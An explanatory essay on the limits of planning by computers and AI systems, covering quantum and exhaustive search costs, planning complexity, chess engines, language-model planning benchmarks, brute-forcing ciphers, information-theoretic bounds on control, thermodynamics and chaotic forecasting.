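The computer starts in a combination of all N plans at once. Each plan has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of finding that plan when someone measures the machine. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. The computer then repeats two steps:

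1. It runs the check on the whole combination, which reverses the sign of the good plan's amplitude.
2. It replaces every amplitude with twice the average amplitude minus the old one.

With four plans, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The first step changes the good plan's amplitude to −1/2, which makes the average 1/4. The second step takes the three bad plans to 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the good plan to 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so a measurement is certain to find the good plan. When the number of plans, N, is large, each early round adds about 2/√N to the good plan's amplitude, and the search takes about 0.79√N rounds.

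The square root of bᵈ is b^(d/2), so the same number of checks reaches about twice the depth. With a year's worth of checks, Colossus 2 would reach about 38 moves instead of 19, and the ultimate laptop about 75 instead of 38. In a real game, a plan has to work against every reply, which takes a different quantum algorithm, but the saving is similar. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that a quantum algorithm that can only check candidates needs at least on the order of √N checks to search N of them, so it can't double the depth again.

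A quantum computer can double the search depth only if it performs all its rounds in sequence. If k quantum computers split N plans equally, each needs about √(N/k) rounds instead of √N, so the search is only √k times faster. A million quantum computers would therefore search only a thousand times faster than one, whereas a million ordinary computers would be a million times faster than one ordinary computer.

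This matters a great deal for AI data centres, which get nearly all their speed from parallel work. If three trillion quantum processors, each completing a billion rounds per second, replaced the chips in Colossus 2, the total number of checks per second would be about the same as now. In a year each processor could search 10³³ plans, and together they could search 3 × 10⁴⁵, enough for 29 moves. That is ten more than with ordinary chips but nine fewer than the doubled figure. Even this estimate is optimistic, because every round has to run the whole check reversibly and correct its errors, and quantum computers so far are much slower than ordinary chips.

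### Planning problems that may have no shortcut

A planner needs to search exhaustively only if no better method exists. In 1994, the computer scientist Tom Bylander published the standard result on whether any method could solve every planning problem quickly. It concerns classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting situation completely and the effect of every action is certain.

A classical planning problem describes the world with n yes-or-no facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the planner can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. The planner has to determine whether any sequence of actions leads from a given starting state to a given goal.

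Bylander proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Classical planning is one of these problems, and a computer can quickly translate any of the others into a planning problem, so a fast method for all of classical planning would give a fast method for everything in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Bylander also found that planning becomes easy only under severe restrictions, for example if actions have no preconditions.

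Planning is difficult partly because plans can be extremely long. For example, a planner might have to turn on a row of n switches that all start off. It can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The switches therefore count upwards in binary, and turning them all on takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions. With 60 switches and one action per second, that would take 37 billion years. The planner never has more than one action available, so it has nothing to search, but the plan is still too long to carry out.

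A planner whose plans are meant to be carried out can ignore plans that are too long to execute. If the plan's length is limited to a fixed power of n, the problem becomes NP-complete. A computer can then check a proposed plan quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

These results concern the worst case. If the usual conjectures are true, every method is slow on some planning problems, but those may be puzzles that no one would ever need to solve. A planner can also avoid the difficulty by accepting that it will sometimes miss a plan that exists. People are subject to the same limits and still make plans. The results do undermine the claim that a superintelligence could quickly find a plan for any achievable goal.

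Lipton describes a worst-case result that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Larry Stockmeyer proved that any circuit able to decide a certain class of logical formulas up to 640 characters long must have more gates than the observable universe has atoms. Lipton notes that a small program might still solve every such formula anyone could produce. Stockmeyer's result applies to circuits that decide all of the formulas correctly, and people have time to write down only a tiny fraction of them.

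### The cost of searching through programs

In 2000, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter extended exhaustive search from plans to programs. He described AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every program that could explain its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never stop.

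Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. Before it starts, AIXItl searches through proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate that reward. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that fits within the same limits and has such a proof.

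There are about 2ˡ programs to try, so each decision takes time of order t × 2ˡ. The ultimate laptop can perform about 2¹⁹³ operations in a year. If each program runs for a billion steps (about 2³⁰), the laptop can handle programs of up to 163 bits when it spends a year on a single decision, and up to 138 bits when it spends a second. All the matter in the universe, working on one decision since the Big Bang, could handle up to 368 bits. A program of 163 bits is about as long as 20 characters of text, and useful programs are usually at least thousands of bits long.

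The factor of 2ˡ comes from finding a good program by trying them all. The program itself needs only t steps per decision, and an ordinary processor can run a billion steps in about a second. So AIXItl's running time rules out this way of finding a good planner, but the planner itself could still run quickly. Bremermann estimated that human genes contain at most 10¹⁰ bits of information. Natural selection produced those genes, and the brains that grow from them, after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

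## How planners succeed without checking every possibility

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions per second. With three minutes for a move, it could have searched less than seven moves ahead if it had checked every possibility. Deep Blue looked much further along the lines that mattered because it skipped most of the others.

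Lipton and his co-author Kenneth Regan sort the ways past Bremermann's limit by whether a planner changes its algorithm, the answer it accepts, or the problem it tries to solve. The table shows some of these changes applied to a 12-step plan with ten options at each step, which has a trillion possible versions.

| Method | Plans or part-plans to check | What the planner risks |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1,000,000,000,000 | Nothing |
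| Alpha-beta pruning, at best | 2,000,000 | Nothing |
| Considering only the three most promising options at each step | 531,441 | Missing the best plan |
| Three parts of four steps each, joined by subgoals | 30,000 | Choosing subgoals that don't fit together |
| Random sampling, for a 99% chance of a plan in the top 1% | 459 | Settling for a plan that is only fairly good |

### Pruning

Alpha-beta pruning works in games where two players take turns. Suppose a chess program has found that move A wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. It then finds that one reply to move B would leave it no better off than before. The program can reject B without checking the opponent's other 34 replies, because they can't make B any better.

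The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves, and there is none if it tries the worst moves first. If it always tries the best move first, it has to consider every option for one player but only one for the other, so the options multiply at only half of the steps. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore found in their 1975 analysis that this reduces the number of positions examined from bᵈ to about 2b^(d/2). A chess program looking four moves deep would examine 2,449 positions instead of 1.5 million. In a year, Colossus 2 could search about 37 moves deep instead of 19.

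A planner without an opponent can prune in a similar way. Once a satnav has found a 50-minute route, it can drop any partial route that already takes 50 minutes.

Chess programs also prune in ways that can go wrong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule in Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, based on the assumption that having to move is never a disadvantage. Stockfish stops searching a position if it would still be good enough after the player passed. The rule can fail in endgames where every available move makes the player's position worse.

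A planner that directs its search well can get much better results from the same computing time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran two versions of the chess engine Stockfish for about 1.5 seconds per position. One had to spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, while the other could divide the time unevenly and neglect bad moves. The second version scored 224 points higher on Elo, the standard chess rating. A player with that lead can expect to take about 78% of the points in a match.

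### Sampling and learned evaluation

A planner can also judge a move from a sample of what might follow. In the simplest version, it plays many random games from the position and takes the average result. About 10,000 games usually give the average to within one percentage point, whether the number of possible games is 10²⁰ or 10¹²⁰. But the average can mislead: if exactly one of the opponent's 35 possible replies defeats a move, the move still looks excellent, because a random opponent misses that reply 34 times in 35.

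Monte Carlo tree search reduces this problem by sampling moves more often if they have done well so far, for both players. Once the search finds the reply that beats the original move, it tries that reply more often, and the original move's average result falls.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero combined this kind of search with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search favours moves with a high probability, a high average result and few visits so far. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate instead of playing the game out. AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict the results of those games and to give more probability to the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then made the next searches better.

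Silver's team played 100 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero may have done as much computing as Stockfish, or more. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, and its network needed far more arithmetic per position than the hand-written formula Stockfish used at the time. Another 5,000 chips had generated its training games. Stockfish was also short of memory. It had one gigabyte for recording the positions it had examined, or about two bits for each of the four billion it went through per move.

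Stockfish now uses a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions, but still searches with alpha-beta pruning. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had a rating of 3652 in April 2026, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. AlphaZero's victory therefore showed the value of learned evaluation, but not that a slow, selective search beats a fast one.

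A network can also play chess well without search. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to score 15 billion moves from 10 million online games, which would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the scores. The network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the one with the highest score. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of Leela's newer networks as also playing at grandmaster level without search.

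At 32 bits per parameter, the DeepMind network takes up less than 10¹⁰ bits, whereas a complete table of best moves would need at least 10⁴⁴. Unlike the table, the network doesn't play perfectly, and its rating against other programs was only 2299. Search still improves play. In the same team's tournament, Leela's network was rated 2418 without search and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. The DeepMind network also depends on a great deal of earlier search, because Stockfish produced all of its training scores.

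### Planning through subgoals

Suppose a planner has to find a 12-step journey from Leeds to a hotel in Lisbon, with ten options at each step. If it first settles on flying from Manchester airport to Lisbon airport, it has three separate problems of four steps each: reaching the first airport, getting to the second, and reaching the hotel. Each has 10⁴ possible plans, so the planner checks 30,000 in total instead of a trillion.

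In general, splitting a plan into k equal parts reduces the work from bᵈ to k × b^(d/k). With a subgoal at every step, the work is only b × d, which grows in proportion to the plan's length. The planner also has to find good subgoals, but some trial and error adds little work compared with what splitting saves. Even if the planner tried 1,000 pairs of airports, it would check only 30 million part-plans.

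Subgoals help less when the parts of a problem interfere with each other. If a traveller takes the quickest route to the airport but leaves their passport at home, no plan for the rest of the journey will work. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that subgoals can turn an exponential search into a linear one, but only under assumptions that many real problems may not meet.

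In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner define a problem's width as, roughly, the number of facts that a planner must track together. Their search keeps a new situation only if it makes some combination of that many facts true for the first time. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible situations but only 4,950 pairs of facts, so if the width is two, the search keeps about 5,000 situations at most. Lipovetzky and Geffner show that many standard test problems have a small width when the goal is a single fact. When the goal has several facts, their planner tries to achieve them one after another.

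### Near-best answers and special structure

A planner that tries 459 plans at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one of the best 1%, because the chance of missing them every time is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. 459 tries are enough however many plans exist. A plan in the top 1% may be acceptable for a delivery schedule, but for a long and delicate task, more than 99% of random plans may fail, so even a plan in the top 1% could be useless.

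Sometimes a planner can guarantee that its answer is close to the best. In Blocks World, a standard test, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, notes that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast, but that finding a near-shortest plan takes time proportional to the number of blocks. One method is to take every block that has to move, put it on the table, and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. Each of these blocks moves at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. For 477 blocks there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, but this method needs at most 954 moves.

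A satnav can find the fastest possible route without checking every route, because the best way to continue from a junction doesn't depend on how the driver got there. The program therefore has to store only the fastest route to each junction. A map with a million junctions has far too many possible routes to check, but the program needs to process each junction only once.

Changing the problem, in Lipton and Regan's sense, means giving up on the general case. For example, a planner may need to handle only networks that can be drawn on a flat page without any lines crossing, and many hard network problems become easier under that restriction.

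### How well language models plan

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text and have no built-in search procedure. Some, known as reasoning models, write out their working before answering, which lets them try an option and then abandon it.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested early reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time and never onto a smaller disc. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In all four puzzles, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

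Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that some of the failures came from how the models were tested. The larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models often cut long lists of moves short with a remark that the pattern continued. In a few trials, models wrote correct programs to print the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Lawsen also pointed out that Tower of Hanoi needs no search, because a simple rule gives each move. These objections don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed on a river crossing that can be solved in 11 moves.

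Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with the long lists by correcting errors at every move. They split the 20-disc puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and ran a language model separately on each, collecting answers until one was a set number of votes ahead of all the others. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors all give the same wrong answer, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 100 million per move. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is then about 99%. Their system completed it without a mistake. Because the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, the experiment tested how reliably the system could carry out a plan, but not whether it could find one.

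In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested whether language models can find plans. They created 360 new tasks of eight types, gave each model one attempt at each task, and checked every plan with a separate program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234, with up to 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, including one with a 1,729-step plan, while GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, solved none.

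The results varied widely by type of task, and Gemini did best where the same actions repeat. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about serving sandwiches, while the best conventional program solved 31. It solved only 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while the best conventional program solved 34. The language models also used far more energy than the conventional programs, which ran on a single processor core. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional programs keep a decisive lead when the task requires the shortest plan.

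To find out how much the models relied on familiar words, the same team replaced all names in the tasks with random strings. Gemini's total fell only from 245 to 231. Its written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight task types, but even on the other four it solved only seven fewer tasks. Renaming can hurt other models more. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms in Blocks World tasks, and the tested language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%.

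Newer models have nearly solved some older planning tests. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks from PlanBench, whose Blocks World tasks use at most five blocks. Tasks with many requirements are still difficult. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 64.0% of the tasks with the shortest descriptions and 50.6% of those with the longest, although length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

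In *LiveGeo* (2026), no model got more than 9% of multi-day itineraries right. One reason is that a single bad choice can spoil the whole itinerary. If a model had to make 12 choices and got each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 7% of its itineraries would be correct.

### Problems with no usable structure

Cryptographers design ciphers to defeat all of these shortcuts. AES, the most widely used cipher, has secret keys of up to 256 bits. A key with one wrong bit produces gibberish just as a completely wrong key does, so an attacker can't tell whether a guess is close. That leaves the attacker no subgoals to aim for and nothing for a learned evaluation to predict.

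A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If Colossus 2 could test one key with every FLOP, it would need almost four billion years to test them all. The ultimate laptop could do it in less than a trillionth of a second, but it would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years for a 256-bit key. Physical limits on computation would therefore prevent a planner from finding a 256-bit key by trial and error.

Nobody has proved that AES can't be broken faster than by trying every key. The best published attacks on a randomly chosen key reduce the work only slightly, but other ciphers have had unexpected weaknesses. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of large numbers, and in 1994 Peter Shor discovered a fast way for a quantum computer to find them.

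Lipton and Regan also ask whether we could live in a world where creating a transcomputational problem would itself take more than 10⁹³ bits of processing. In such a world, nobody would come across one. A cipher with a 309-bit key and no shortcut for breaking it would show that our world is different, because anyone can create a key by tossing a coin 309 times.

Attackers often avoid the hard problem of breaking a cipher. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message can steal the recipient's phone, guess a weak password or trick the recipient into revealing the contents. A cipher therefore blocks a plan only if every version of the plan requires breaking the cipher.

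### Judging a particular plan

A plan is less likely to need something like exhaustive search if a nearly correct version is still useful, if the planner can complete one part without undoing another, or if people already solve similar problems, as they do when they plan a company's year. For example, a delivery schedule with one van in the wrong place still gets most parcels delivered, so a planner can improve it bit by bit. That doesn't work when searching for a key, because a nearly correct key opens nothing.

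A more direct test is to solve small versions of the problem and measure how the work grows. If each extra delivery doubles the work, adding 100 deliveries multiplies it by about 10³⁰. If doubling the number of deliveries multiplies the work by only four or eight, faster computers can handle much larger schedules. This test can mislead if the large cases differ from the small ones.

For problems written as facts and actions, a program can estimate the length of the shortest plan without finding it, by ignoring the fact that actions can undo each other's effects. Debnath and colleagues found that this decades-old method ranked problems very accurately, with an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They tested it only on problems small enough to solve by a short exhaustive search.

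### Why extra search brings diminishing returns

Even with good methods, each increase in computing usually improves the plan by less than the one before. If the quality of random plans follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 plans is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. Doing a thousand times as much work therefore increases the gain over a typical plan by only about half.

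Some tasks also have a best possible result. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and experts believe the same is true of chess, so past some point more search can't improve a player's results against a perfect opponent. The gains shrink at different rates for different methods. When Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero and Stockfish more time per move, AlphaZero improved more.

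Scoring errors reduce the gains further, because the planner has often overrated the plan with the highest score. If the errors vary as much as the true quality of the plans, the top-scoring plan out of a million is on average only 3.4 standard deviations better than a typical one. That is hardly better than the best of 1,000 plans with perfect scoring. If the errors come from missing facts about the world, the planner needs better information, which more search can't provide.

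## How much information a planner needs to steer its surroundings

Missing information limits what a planner can achieve, however much it computes. A planner can respond to the state of the world only through the data in its sensors and memory. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, shows that no calculation on that data can add information about the world. For example, a planner with no data about a fair coin toss in another room will guess wrong half the time on average, even with a computer the size of a galaxy.

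Lacking information is different from lacking computing power. An RSA public key determines the matching private key, so an attacker with the public key has all the information needed and lacks only the computing power. With the hidden coin, the information itself is missing, so more computing power doesn't help.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) worked out how much a planner can gain from what it knows. They measured steering by the drop in a system's entropy, which falls when a system that could start in any of many states reliably ends in one of a few.

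We can measure a planner's knowledge of a system by mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. Let X be the state of the system at the start and A the planner's action. The mutual information I(X; A) is H(X) − H(X|A), where H(X) is the entropy of the starting state and H(X|A) is the average entropy that remains for someone who has seen the action. A planner with a blind policy ignores the state of the system, so its action reveals nothing about that state and the mutual information is zero.

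If X′ is the state afterwards, the theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where B is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond B.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a short proof:

1. Group together all the cases in which the planner takes the same action, a. Within the group it does the same thing whatever the state, just as a blind policy would, so it can't lower the group's entropy by more than B. That means H(X′|a) ≥ H(X|a) − B.
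2. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the planner took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A).

Together these give H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B, where H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information between X and A. B has to cover every starting distribution because the states within one group may be distributed quite differently from the states overall.

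For example, two switches that are each equally likely to be on or off have four possible states and two bits of entropy. The planner wants both off and can flip either switch, both or neither. Flipping switches without looking only rearranges the four states, so B is zero.

| What the planner sees | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
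| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both switches, misreading each one time in ten | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Both switches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In every row the planner removes as much entropy as the theorem allows, but it could do worse. If it flipped the second switch whenever the first was on, it would use one bit of information and remove no entropy, because the four states would again only change places. If there were a reset button that turned both switches off, a blind planner could press it and remove both bits, so B would be 2 and the planner would need no information.

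### Why removing entropy is not the same as reaching a goal

A planner that always leaves both switches on also removes two bits of entropy, but it fails if the goal was to turn them off. Some goals even require increasing entropy. A card-shuffling machine succeeds by making the order of the cards as uncertain as possible. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control.

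The theorem can also become useless when the planner has an irrelevant option. Suppose it has a hammer that jams both switches in the on position. A blind planner could use the hammer to remove two bits of entropy, so B rises to 2. The theorem then no longer implies that turning the switches off takes any information, although doing so still takes two bits.

The theorem in *Do-Divergence* avoids this problem by using a different comparison. Imagine that the planner takes each action as often as before, but at random, without regard to what it observes. The relative entropy between the planner's real outcomes and these random ones can't exceed the mutual information between its actions and its observations. If the planner reaches its goal with probability p, and its randomised version does so with probability q, it follows that

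p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

A planner that sees both switches always succeeds, so its success probability p is 1. It takes each of the four actions equally often, and choosing among them at random would succeed one time in four. It therefore needs at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whether or not there is a hammer in the room. To succeed 90% of the time against the same random baseline, it would need at least 1.37 bits.

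A 2026 extension of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers goals written as target probabilities, such as an even mix of several outcomes. It compares the planner with the best blind policy in the same situation, instead of the best over all starting distributions. If the planner's outcomes come closer to the target than that policy's, the difference sets a minimum on the planner's mutual information with the world, up to a correction term. The extension assumes finitely many observations, actions and outcomes, but both the planner and the world may behave randomly.

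### How much a planner must know about how the world works

All these bounds concern the current state of the world, such as which switches are on. A planner also needs to know what its actions do. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much information a perfect policy contains about the effects of its actions.

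The model world has n states, with m actions available in each. Every action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. The agent always sees the exact state, takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward depends on the state and must differ between at least two states. Before learning anything, an observer considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely.

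If the observer then learns which policy is optimal, they gain exactly n log₂ m bits of information. There are mⁿ policies, and almost every world has exactly one best policy. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of worlds. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits.

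In a world with 1,000 states and four actions, the best policy contains 2,000 bits about the world. A complete model would contain far more, since it would have to specify about four million probabilities. An agent with a single goal needs to know which action is best in each state, but not what the other actions would do.

The formula is a poor guide to worlds with simple rules. For chess, with 10⁴⁴ positions and about 35 moves in each, it would give 5 × 10⁴⁴ bits, although the rules fit on a few pages. The figure is so large because the calculation treats worlds without regularities as typical. Harwood and colleagues extend the calculation to other starting assumptions, but only if these treat all actions alike. The result also applies only to policies that are exactly optimal.

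A planner with many goals has to know more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. Harwood and colleagues object that the proof relies on an unnatural class of goals, written in a formal language for statements about time. Neither result requires the planner to store its model in any particular form, so the compressed models described earlier are still possible.

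### How one bit can unlock half a million

A small amount of information can give a planner a lot of control over part of the world. Suppose a vault contains a memory of a million random bits. Anyone who enters the right 50-bit password can overwrite the memory with a message of their choice. A wrong password changes nothing, and each planner gets one attempt.

A planner that guesses the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of being right, so on average it removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy from the memory, while a planner that knows the password removes a million bits. If a planner knows 49 bits of the password, it has an even chance of guessing the last one, and on average removes 500,000 bits of entropy. Observing the last bit raises this to a million, so one bit of observation lets the planner remove an average of 500,000 more bits of entropy.

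This is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem because B covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be the blind planner's guess. In that case the blind planner overwrites the whole memory, so B is a million bits, as much as the informed planner removes. The bound from *Do-Divergence* also holds, because raising the chance of success from 2⁻⁵⁰ to certainty takes at least 50 bits, which the informed planner has.

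The second law of thermodynamics holds too. Overwriting a million random bits releases at least a million times kT ln 2 of heat, and the vault's power supply provides the energy. The planner already had the million bits of its message, and the vault's builders had already made the machinery for writing them, so the password determines only whether that machinery runs.

Ignition keys, bank accounts and dam gates work in much the same way. A planner whose sensors supply few bits can therefore still have considerable influence. A planner can also gather information by acting. If the vault allowed a billion guesses per second, a planner that started with no information would open it within two weeks, because each failed guess rules out one password.

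### Where the entropy goes

The total entropy of an isolated system can't fall, so an optimiser can lower entropy in one place only if the rest of the accounts balance. Daniel C, who has worked on the thermodynamics of computation with the researcher Aram Ebtekar, describes three ways to do this in a post on the Alignment Forum:

- **Releasing heat.** The optimiser raises the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much as it lowers the entropy of its target.
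- **Filling its memory.** The optimiser measures the target and stores the result, so entropy moves from the target into the memory.
- **Using what it already knows.** If the memory already contains a copy of the target's state, the optimiser can clear the target without raising entropy anywhere else.

A planner with two blank bits of memory can turn off two switches by copying their positions and then flipping every switch that is on. The switches go from two bits of entropy to none, while the memory goes from none to two. Flipping the switches adds no entropy, but copying their positions uses up the blank memory. To repeat the job, the planner has to clear its memory, and the Landauer limit then applies.

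Information and energy can substitute for each other. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that operates a tiny door in a wall dividing a container of gas. The demon opens the door only for molecules coming from the left, so eventually they all end up on the right. *Do-Divergence* shows that gathering n molecules this way takes at least n bits of mutual information. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.4 × 10²² molecules, so the demon needs at least that many bits. It can collect them as it works by watching a small area around the door, so it doesn't need them all at the start.

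A piston can squeeze the same air into half the space without any information about individual molecules. If the air stays at room temperature, this takes at least 70 joules of work, which ends up as heat in the room. This minimum is kT ln 2 per molecule, the same as the minimum work needed to erase the demon's records. The piston is an example of a blind policy with a large B, and much of industry works like this. A freezer or a furnace changes the state of an enormous number of molecules while measuring little more than a temperature.

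For many tasks that take planning, reducing entropy requires very little energy. Putting a million shuffled books in order removes about 18 million bits of entropy, which at room temperature releases at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of heat. Lifting a single book onto a shelf takes several joules. The second law therefore hardly limits a planner that rearranges large objects. Friction, weight and the energy used by motors matter far more.

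If the system has a pattern, such as a row of switches that alternate between on and off, a planner can store a short program that generates the readings instead of storing each one. Computing can't shorten a record that has no pattern. Daniel C argues that the length of the shortest program that generates the state is a better measure of what an optimiser must store than ordinary entropy, because that length depends on the actual state and not on anyone's beliefs about it.

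### Measuring steering in bits per joule

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi propose two measures of how efficiently an AI system turns energy into information, one for learning and one for control.

The learning measure is the number of new bits about the structure of its environment that the system stores per joule it uses. This stored structure is called "epiplexity". For example, if a robot enters one of eight equally likely mazes and works out which one it is in, it gains three bits.

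The control measure uses empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between a system's actions and what its sensors later detect. A robot that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment. Dividing empowerment by the energy the actions are expected to use gives bits per joule.

If a system has to reuse its memory, Landauer's principle suggests a limit of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature for both learning and control. Takahashi and Hayashi derive the learning limit from earlier results on the thermodynamics of learning, but they offer the control limit only as a plausible benchmark.

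They also show that the learning score has no upper limit if the energy needed to prepare the system's memory is left out. Suppose a system receives n blank bits of memory from outside. It can copy n bits about its environment into them by reversible steps, and if it works slowly enough, the heat released can be arbitrarily close to zero. Counting the energy needed to prepare the blank memory restores the limit. Learning and energy use are therefore tightly linked only if everything useful that enters the system is counted.

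One worked example compares two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters, trained on the same text. The larger model predicts text better, so a compression program using it would need 0.45 fewer bits per token (a word or part of a word), which saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

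That figure depends heavily on the amount of test text, which is an arbitrary choice. With ten billion tokens instead of one billion, the same two models would score one bit per joule. The energy is also an estimate based on an assumed chip efficiency. The figure can help compare models tested in the same way, but the gap between 0.1 and 3.5 × 10²⁰ doesn't measure how far AI is from a physical limit.

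Perrier's "watts per intelligence" also uses Landauer's principle to relate energy to performance on tasks. Takahashi and Hayashi find it informative but object that it doesn't separate learning from control.

It is still unclear whether a high score on either of the paper's measures goes with better planning. The paper gives no worked example for control and names concrete benchmarks as the next step. Empowerment, the control measure, describes what a system could do rather than what it chooses to do, so two robots with identical bodies and the same energy use get the same score even if one plans well and the other moves at random. The learning measure has a similar gap, because a system can store a great deal about its environment without using any of it to reach a goal.

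### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a planner measures the starting state with an error of δ, then after a time t the error in its forecast is about δe^(λt), where λ is a number called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ gives the forecast time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

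Forecast time therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision, much as search depth grows only with the logarithm of computing power.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days (λ ≈ 0.35 per day), and the forecast is useless once its temperatures are wrong by 8 °C.

| Error in the starting temperatures | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 8 days |
| 0.05 °C | 15 days |
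| 0.0005 °C | 28 days |
| 0.0000005 °C | 48 days |

Measuring a million times more precisely lets a planner forecast only six times as far ahead. A forecast for a year ahead would need starting errors of about 10⁻⁵⁴ °C, which no thermometer could achieve. The calculation also assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere and unlimited computing power. Faster computers can improve a forecast by reducing errors in the model, but they can't make up for missing measurements. The real atmosphere is probably less predictable than the calculation implies, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

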